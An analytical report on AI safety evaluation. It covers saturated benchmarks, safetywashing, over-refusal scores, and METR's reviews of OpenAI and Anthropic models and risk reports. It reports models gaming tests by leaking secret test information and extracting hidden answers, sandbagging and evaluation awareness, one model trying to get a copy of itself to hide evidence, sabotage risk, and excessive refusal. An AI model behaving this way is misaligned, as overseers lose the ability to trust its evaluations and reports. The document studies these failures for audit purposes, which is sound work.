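A test can also stop distinguishing between models once they reach its lowest possible score. OpenAI built a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement on the test, but no later model can score better than zero, even if it is much safer. As with harmful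 answers to hostile prompts, zero failures in a limited number of runs doesn't mean zero risk.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a developer can meet a required number of testing days while giving testers a weaker version of the model.

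AIR-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the AI Safety Index, has a similar weakness. It consists of 5,694 requests that a model ought to refuse, so a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, the Chinese company Z.ai has the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight companies with results, 0.94. It also has the lowest score, 0.46, on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. One would expect this pattern from a model that refuses too readily, although it doesn't prove that Z.ai aimed for a high AIR-Bench score. Reading the two scores together makes excessive refusal easier to detect. Z.ai also publishes its weights, so others can modify the model, and even an accurate score would apply only to the version Z.ai released.

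A score can also rise without any gaming. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared the safety benchmarks of the time with general capability across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and the amount of computing used in training. If a benchmark's correlation with capability is 0.9, capability statistically accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in the safety score. A developer could then raise the score by training a larger model, with no extra safety work, and report the increase as an improvement in safety.

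Such benchmarks can still be useful. A model that knows more may give fewer false medical answers, which helps its users. But the rise in the score isn't evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded, and a more capable model may be more dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't cover.

Some evaluators have since tried to choose tests that pass this check. According to the Future of Life Institute, the six tests on the CAIS dashboard have a low correlation with general capability. They cover behaviours such as lying under pressure and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a task. A low correlation rules out general capability as the explanation for a score, but random scores would also have a low correlation, so evaluators still need positive evidence that the tests track safety. Models' rankings also differ between tests. xAI's Grok 4.3 did far better than any other model on harmful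 behaviour in text adventure games, but scored within a point of the worst model on resisting attacks against agents.

### Three time horizons for one model

In the cases so far, people had a reason to raise the score, but models can also raise it themselves. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated a horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

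METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

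METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has something in its favour. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so it seems fair to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so this could understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes makes some sense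 if the concern is what a model can achieve by any means, but finding the answer to a test is a different skill from completing a project that has no answer to find.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a regulator required extra safeguards above 40 hours, the model would be exempt under the standard rule but not under the other two. The outcome would depend on the choice of rule, but a reader who saw only the final figure would take it for a plain measurement. Writing the rule into the procedure makes the result more repeatable, but doesn't show that the rule is right. Reviewers also have to decide which attempts count as cheating, and METR warns that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

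METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art at software and research tasks, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but combining them was a scored judgement at best, and the time horizon contributed little to it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

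### Models that recognise a test

A model may also act differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators call this recognition evaluation awareness. A model that uses it to underperform deliberately is "sandbagging", which would make dangerous capabilities look weaker than they are. On tests of behaviour, evaluators usually worry instead that a model will behave better than it would outside the test.

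Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's knowledge or block its release. According to OpenAI's playbook, the model kept answering correctly. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and 0% of the comparison samples. The set-up gave it strong hints, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often it recognises ordinary tests. The correct answers are still weaker evidence against sandbagging, since the model may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

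A little arithmetic shows what this can do to an indicator. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $r_1$ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and $r_0$ its rate when it notices nothing. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0.$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 5%. If its successor recognises 95% of them, the measured rate drops to 0.5%, and the developer could report a tenfold improvement in good faith even though behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed.

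METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour and would probably notice worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A fall from 48% to 0% on a test of unauthorised attacks therefore does not by itself show whether the new model respects limits or recognises this kind of test.

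An auditor can ask for the share of runs in which the model shows signs of recognising the test, and compare its behaviour in runs with and without those signs. The comparison is imperfect because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Records of the model's behaviour in daily use inside the company are better evidence, but METR notes that getting them requires deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test doesn't provide.

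### Benchmarks in the AI Safety Index

Four of the nine items in the Index's Current Harms domain are sets of safety benchmarks. They have a real advantage over the incident reports in the same domain, because every company's model faces the same questions. Incident reports depend on press coverage, and a company with more users will probably have more of them. But the results for two companies show how much the benchmarks can miss:

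| | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CAIS tests (lower is better) | 57.7 | 47.1 |
| Reviewers' grade for Current Harms | C | F |

On these four averages, xAI did at least as well as Google DeepMind, but the reviewers failed it, largely because of reports that people had used its model, Grok, to produce sexual images of children on a large scale and to "nudify" people in photographs. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Future of Life Institute agrees that its approach probably understates the harm, and names wrongful deaths and AI-associated psychosis among the harms that standard tests don't capture.

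The averages also needed checking. Google DeepMind's HELM Safety result combines five tests, and the sheet gives its model 0.00 on one of them, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Random guessing would score higher, so the scoring software most likely couldn't read the format of the answers. The average of 0.87 appears to leave this test out, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. The company's AIR-Bench average is lower than all four of the category scores it should summarise, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

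Other entries are easy to misread. The sheet describes a virology test as the rate at which models refuse hazardous questions, then includes it in an average where lower is better. The figures presumably show how often models failed to refuse, but a reviewer who relied on the description would conclude that Mistral, which scored 100, refused every time. Alibaba Cloud has no result for resisting attacks on agents, so its CAIS average covers only the other five tests. If it had scored the same as DeepSeek on that test, its average would have been 62.1 instead of 56.3, and it would have ranked below DeepSeek. Meta's newest model has no results on any of the four items, so the reviewers had to grade the company on the other five.

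## How expert judgement has fared against measurement

The AI Safety Index's reviewers failed xAI on current harms, although the company's benchmark averages were at least as good as Google DeepMind's. The reviewers may well have been right, but nobody can prove it because no agreed record exists of how much harm each company's models have done. In some other fields the outcome eventually becomes known, and researchers have used it to compare the accuracy of experts and formulas.

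### Formulas against clinicians

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace comparisons of expert judgement with measurement back to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people released on parole in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists, who made their own predictions, did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

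Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the subject famous with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' judgement with a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study, once a statistical error in one of them is taken into account.

Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies comparing experts with formulas, on subjects from medical diagnosis to job performance and bankruptcy. They counted a result as a win if the gap was at least as large as the one between 60% and 50% correct. Formulas won 64 times, tied 64 times and lost 8 times, even though the experts usually had all the information the formula used, and more. Training and experience made little difference, and the eight studies that the experts won had nothing obvious in common. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald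 and colleagues, 2000), reported an average advantage for formulas of about 10% in accuracy, with substantial wins in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis. The typical advantage of formulas is therefore modest, but experts rarely beat them by a substantial margin.

Grove and Meehl count ties between experts and formulas in the formula's favour because formulas are generally cheaper. That argument is weaker for an audit, because much of the cost comes from collecting evidence that a formula would also need.

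A formula in these studies is any rule that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and the inputs can be expert judgements. One such formula was a 30-item scale that Wittman published in 1941 for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were highly interpretive, and Wittman used judgement to choose the item weights from earlier research. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists' overall predictions.

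This research is mostly about how people combine information, and it gives an auditor no reason to stop asking experts for ratings. It suggests that once a panel has scored the separate criteria, a rule fixed in advance should combine the scores, such as taking the lowest of the three access scores. An auditor could use both a rule and an overall impression, but someone would still have to choose when one passed a developer and the other failed it, and Grove and Meehl regard this compromise as a way of avoiding the issue.

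### Why crude formulas beat the experts who supply them

The psychologist Robyn Dawes offered an explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared several ways of combining the same cues, meaning the pieces of information on which a prediction rests. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with the outcome:

| Prediction | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
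|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

A statistician can imitate a judge by estimating, from the judge's own predictions, how much weight the judge gives each cue. The resulting formula beat the average judge in all five studies, perhaps because it applies the judge's policy consistently. But formulas with random weights did about as well, provided that each cue counted in the right direction. The judges' useful knowledge seems to have been which cues to look at and whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

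A little algebra shows why equal weights work. Take $M$ cues, rescaled to have the same spread, with an average correlation of $c$ with the outcome and $d$ with one another. The correlation between their plain average and the outcome is

$$R = \frac{Mc}{\sqrt{M + M(M-1)d}}.$$

With four cues, $c = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, $R$ is 0.47, so the average predicts much better than a typical single cue. The exact weights matter less than people expect. If two cues are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates at 0.80 with a score that counts the second double.

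Dawes also describes a study by Hillel Einhorn that tested doctors' observations separately from their overall judgements. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' own records did predict survival. This is a concern for scorecards such as the AI Safety Index, where reviewers go straight to a grade for a whole domain.

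Even if some outcomes were known, an auditor would have too few cases to fit weights to them. Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights. SaferAI scored twelve developers on 65 criteria, and fitting weights to that many criteria would take known outcomes for roughly 1,000 to 1,300 developers.

Equal weights can also help when people disagree about values. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, while opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides had been arguing about particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better at stopping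 an attacker than the existing one and less likely to injure, and the city adopted it. A scorecard may not include a developer that is better on every criterion. If two developers are each better on half of the criteria, the choice of weights decides which comes first.

Adding up cues works well when a higher value on each is better, whatever the others show. Tester access doesn't meet this condition, because extra days help little if testers have the wrong model. A fixed rule can include a minimum requirement, but someone who understands testing has to recognise that it needs one.

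### The broken leg

Meehl described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then the sociologist hears that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to have appeared in the data, so the sociologist should disregard its prediction.

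The example works because the fact is easy to verify and its consequence is nearly certain. An auditor might have a formula that rates a developer's security highly, and then learn from a police report that somebody stole the model's weights last week. The theft counts as a broken leg, but an expert's feeling that the head of security was evasive in an interview doesn't, although it might be a good reason to ask for more records.

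Experts tend to overrule formulas too often. Dawes, Meehl and David Faust concluded in 1989 that clinicians who can overrule a formula at will find so many exceptions that they usually end up less accurate than the formula. Suppose a formula gives the right pass-or-fail verdict in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert overrules it in 15 cases and is right in 6 of them. The expert corrects 6 errors but introduces 9, so the total rises from 20 to 23. Overruling helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks, and this formula is wrong in only one case out of five overall.

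### Forecasting what AI does for programmers

Most of these studies are decades old and concern people, not technology. In a more recent test, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each of the 246 tasks. They also described the trial to outside experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts.

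| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning | −38% |
| The programmers, beforehand | −24% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The programmers had a fair idea of which tasks were long, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how their times with and without AI compared, and their view barely changed after they finished the trial. They could not observe this difference directly, because nobody did the same task both ways.

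The measurement also relied on the programmers' judgement. Tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed, but those tasks also happened to be slightly harder, going by the programmers' forecasts. Adjusting for this difference gives the 19% figure.

It was reasonable to expect a speed-up. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 96 Google engineers, in which those with AI spent about 21% less time on a complex task, though the confidence interval was large. METR's programmers had forecast 24%, which is close to that estimate. The outside experts knew that these programmers were working on large, familiar projects, which probably made AI less useful, but their forecasts didn't allow for this nearly enough.

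In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the measurement with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among ten of the original programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less among 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. Many programmers were no longer willing to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the keenest users and many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR thinks programmers probably gain more from AI now than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

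Surveys can still reach the people who refused to take part, but they again rely on people's own estimates. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that they were correcting for the bias the trial had revealed, though they may instead have overcorrected. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and judged that both were exaggerating.

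This research matters for audits because developers have to judge how much their models are speeding up the creation of stronger ones. According to METR, Anthropic's published reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and its report on Claude Mythos used a poll of 130. An auditor shouldn't treat such a poll as a measurement, because it averages opinions on a question that the programmers in METR's first trial got wrong by about 40 percentage points.

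### Benchmarks and the laboratory

Experts have made the opposite mistake about benchmarks, underestimating AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records on other subjects) to predict future AI results. When the institute checked four of these questions in 2025, the specialists had given an average probability of about 25% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters about 10%. One of these outcomes was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which the specialists had given less than 9%. Four questions on related subjects are a small test, since one unexpected advance can make all the forecasts wrong. But in 2026, recent benchmark results again suggested that the median expert on the institute's current panel was substantially underestimating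 progress.

People can underestimate how fast AI models' test scores will rise and still overestimate how much a high score matters in practice. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Models were already doing well on written biology tests, so an auditor who relied on those tests to assess the risk of biological weapons might have expected the AI group to do clearly better.

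The trial can't rule out such an advantage, though, because only about nine people finished in total. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to the much stronger ones released since.

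In a 2025 survey by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and expected it to rise to 1.5% once a model could match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting experiments on a written test. Most of the experts thought no model would do this until after 2030, but tests suggested that one already had by April 2025. The laboratory trial shows that a forecast of danger based on a test score needs evidence for the link between the two, as well as for the score. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong about the risk, because a trained biologist might gain more from a model than a novice does.

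### When the hospital inspectors and the risk score disagreed

Inspection resembles auditing more than parole decisions or programming do. England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, used to calculate a risk score from routine statistics for each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). It also sent large teams of experts to inspect and rate the trusts. In 2017, Alex Griffiths and colleagues checked whether the scores had predicted the ratings.

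They hadn't. When the researchers split 103 trusts into high and low risk, the split matched the inspectors' later division into good and poor performers in 47.6% of cases, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The inspectors gave poor ratings to 43 trusts that the scores had put at low risk. Counting only the highest risk band as a warning raised the accuracy to 72.8%, but this caught just 6 of the 13 trusts that inspectors rated "Inadequate". (Accuracy flatters a warning system when failures are rare. A rule that never gave a warning would have been right about 87% of these trusts and caught none of the inadequate ones.)

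Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the regulator couldn't use the scores to decide where to inspect first. That is fair if the aim is to predict what inspectors will say, but it doesn't show that the inspectors were right about the hospitals. Alan Boyd and colleagues, also in 2017, asked individual inspectors to rate ten short descriptions taken from inspection reports. Agreement varied widely between descriptions, and groups were more reliable than individuals. Inspectors agreed more about how good the care was than about which domain a piece of evidence belonged to, such as safety or leadership. AI scorecards could have the same problem, since a reviewer could count a missing incident report against either governance or information sharing.

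Unreliable ratings weaken any correlation, even with a perfect predictor. If the score and the rating have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, and the properties behind them have a correlation of $r$, the correlation an analyst can expect to see is

$$r_{\text{seen}} = r\sqrt{\rho_x\rho_y}.$$

With reliabilities of 0.8 for the score and 0.5 for the ratings, the correlation between them would be only 0.63 even if both measured the same thing. Unreliability alone wouldn't explain a result as poor as the one Griffiths and colleagues found. The statistics may have covered the wrong aspects of care, or the inspectors may have given too much weight to what they happened to see during a few days on site. The statistics and the inspectors could also both have been right about different things, since a hospital can have a low death rate and a badly run outpatient department.

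Choosing between these explanations requires evidence that is independent of both the experts and the measurements, such as a later review of patients' records. An AI audit needs the same kind of evidence when a panel disagrees with a benchmark. The auditor can check the benchmark for faulty questions and the panel's ratings for signs of a halo effect, but finding a fault in one doesn't prove the other right.

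### Too few outcomes to test a formula

The research on formulas may not apply to frontier AI safety. Parole boards learn who reoffends and universities learn what grades students get, so researchers could test a formula against thousands of outcomes. AI safety has no comparable record, so an auditor can neither fit a formula nor test it. Developers can also game a formula once they know it, whereas prisoners can't change their age or previous offences.

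The usual reply is that experts lack those outcomes too. Without them, experts get no prompt feedback, which was one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Dawes faced a similar objection from people who thought experts would predict better than formulas if the outcome were more important or further away. He answered that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, that nobody had explained why formulas would lose more accuracy than experts, and that critics had not produced an example in 25 years.

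This reply puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a panel's overall impression is more accurate than a simple sum of its scores, but it doesn't show that the sum is accurate. Dawes recommended equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's eventual success in a profession, reasoning that experts know roughly which cues matter and in which direction. Experts in AI safety may not know this. For example, a more detailed safety framework could indicate a careful company or just a large legal department. If most of the cues reward paperwork, the sum will consistently overrate companies that produce a lot of it.

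The old research probably applies fairly well to combining audit scores, because the weakness it found lies in how people put many facts together, whatever the subject. But it offers no substitute for experts in deciding what to score, and their choices remain mostly untested. Auditors could start to test those choices on smaller outcomes that can be checked within months, such as whether a second team can reproduce a developer's results. They would have to record the panel's prediction and the formula's before the outcome is known.

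## Reviewing a safety claim when the measurements no longer decide it

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then, its best model had reached the top of most of the tests that could have settled the question, so the claim rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees.

The claim comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The worry is that AI systems able to do research and development (R&D) by themselves could speed up a technical field so much that whoever controls them gains a sudden advantage over everyone else. If the systems had dangerous goals, people might lose control of them altogether. Research on AI itself is the most worrying case, because each model could help to build a better one. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to do all this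 work, and gave five pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 on average |
| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the "rule-out" line of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher |
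| Pace of progress across models | Roughly steady for a year, stated with "low confidence" |

The 0.6 threshold was itself a judgement by the designer of the tests. A score below it would have shown that the model was not as good as an entry-level researcher. A score above it doesn't prove that the model is that good, because many of the tasks are scaled-down versions of real projects, and a model may do well on those but fail on longer ones. Anthropic was therefore entitled to look for other evidence. But when a model crosses a threshold and its developer uses another argument to reach the conclusion that a lower score would have supported, an auditor should examine that argument closely.

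Models were also reaching the top scores on public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun published research from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development anyway, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That's probably right, but outsiders then depend on evidence that a company has collected and summarised itself.

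### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. It included people from general research and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had focused on heavy users. The employees reported that the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

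Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold, but according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), three had originally answered that a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Checking surprising answers is sensible, but nobody asked the other eleven whether they had misread the question too, so the checks could only reduce the number of worrying answers.

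METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) classed the survey's small sample as a minor issue and its lack of lower-probability answers as a significant one. The lowest probability on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. A larger sample would not have fixed this. METR suggested adding an answer below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

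The survey's opening also described it to employees as one of the main inputs for ruling in or out "ASL-4", a higher tier in Anthropic's system of safety levels. The heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge employees towards reassuring answers. It also doubted that employees could judge AI's effect on their work, given how badly the programmers in its own trial had judged it.

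### METR's verdict on automated research

METR worked on the review from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from tracking the pace of progress. METR could also use private material from its March review of sabotage risk, including answers to more than two dozen questions.

Its objections went beyond the survey. Anthropic had argued that its model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed research up enormously without doing all of it. Suppose AI makes a share $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

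$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

METR's example is a company where AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction. If choosing the direction used to take 10% of the time and AI did everything else almost instantly, research would go nearly ten times as fast. A shortage of computing power would probably prevent a gain that large, but the objection is sound. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry concern models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its argument covered only full automation.

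METR also wanted a reason for the assumption that AI research can serve as an early warning for other fields. It thought the assumption was probably right, but said it couldn't investigate because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. With only the original report to rely on, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Its agreement rested largely on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that anyone had automated an important field of research.

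Public use is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. It also comes too late for an auditor who has to reach a verdict before a launch, and a model that a company keeps for its own staff never has a public record. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the claim nor the review covered.

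METR published two versions of the review in May. The original assesses the report as METR received it, and the updated version allows for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original. The main difference concerns one of the five employees, whom Anthropic counted as answering "no" to a question the employee had never directly answered. In the original, METR treated this as a significant issue with the information provided. It removed the issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer.

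METR had already repeated the miscount in its March review, where it wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones, as Anthropic's summary had implied. A reviewer who works from a developer's summaries can pass on the developer's mistakes, and even in May METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The agreement gave Anthropic a general veto over publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR hopes to remove the veto from future agreements. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

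### Similar verdicts on sabotage, with different support

METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims about sabotage twice before. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by tampering with safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the March 2026 review covered Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares METR's ratings of the main claim in these reviews and the updated May review:

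| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Very low risk from sabotage | Very low but not negligible risk from sabotage | Very low risk from automated R&D |
| Quality of the reasoning | Non-critical issues | Significant issues | Significant issues |
| Adequacy of the information | Non-critical issues | Sufficient | Sufficient, assuming corrections |
| METR's view of the claim | Agree | Agree | Agree |
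| What METR's agreement relied on | Mainly Anthropic's evidence and reasoning | Anthropic's case, plus weeks of public use without major incidents | Mainly METR's tests and months of public use |

("Non-critical" and "significant" mean the same thing here. METR changed the label between reviews.)

The last row changes most between October and March. In October, METR thought that Anthropic's evidence was rigorous enough to support its conclusion. METR's main disagreement was that the model might be reasoning in harmful ways without writing this down, but this only slightly reduced its confidence. It agreed fully with Anthropic about all nine listed ways in which sabotage might lead to catastrophe. In March, the list had eight ways, and METR agreed fully about five and "mostly" about the other three. It said that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use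 for weeks. It was also uncertain whether Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model might recognise a test and behave better.

METR checked the redactions against four criteria: their scope, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The October redactions were small and covered matters such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. METR found them justified but asked Anthropic to summarise some of the missing information about differences between models, and Anthropic added some details. Four of the five March redactions were labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little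 downside. None of this had much influence on METR's conclusions.

METR's review is useful to readers who can't see the redacted passages, but METR can't vouch for material it never received. Some of its October findings depended on the assumption that Anthropic had answered in good faith, and METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

Both sabotage reviews led Anthropic to revise its report. An earlier draft of the October review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9. In March, Anthropic's revisions led METR to remove 2 significant and 6 minor issues. Some of these changes improved the argument and others only clarified the wording, so the lower counts don't measure improvement in safety.

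### Arguments instead of numbers

METR rates each claim in a few categories but gives no numerical scores, and most of each review is argument. That argument matters because the ratings can miss important differences. In the table above, the main claims in March and May got identical ratings, although METR found the May evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion and made no such finding in March.

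The ratings hide weaknesses in the developer's argument because METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR disagree with the developer's conclusion. A bad argument for a true conclusion therefore can't be rated critical. METR says that without outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some of the May issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough. Rating separately whether the developer's evidence establishes the claim on its own would solve this problem.

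A written explanation also lets a reader find the weak step in the argument. Someone who trusts staff surveys more than METR does can reject the objection to the surveys and still accept the one about acceleration. A score of 3 out of 5 would have combined the two objections, so the reader couldn't have judged them separately.

Nobody knows exactly what a risk rating of "very low" means. One reviewer might use it for a chance of 1 in 10,000 and another for 1 in 50, and they would appear to agree. METR calls the sabotage risk "low" in the summary of its October review and "very low" in the body. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that there seems to be no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", which leaves the final rating "kind of vibey". METR also publishes one rating per claim, so readers can't tell whether its reviewers agreed.

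Numerical estimates would be more useful for the steps of the argument than for the chance of a catastrophe. Each reviewer could have written down a probability that Claude Opus 4.6 would replace an entry-level researcher within three months. By summer, everyone could have checked the forecasts against what happened.

### Four companies in one report

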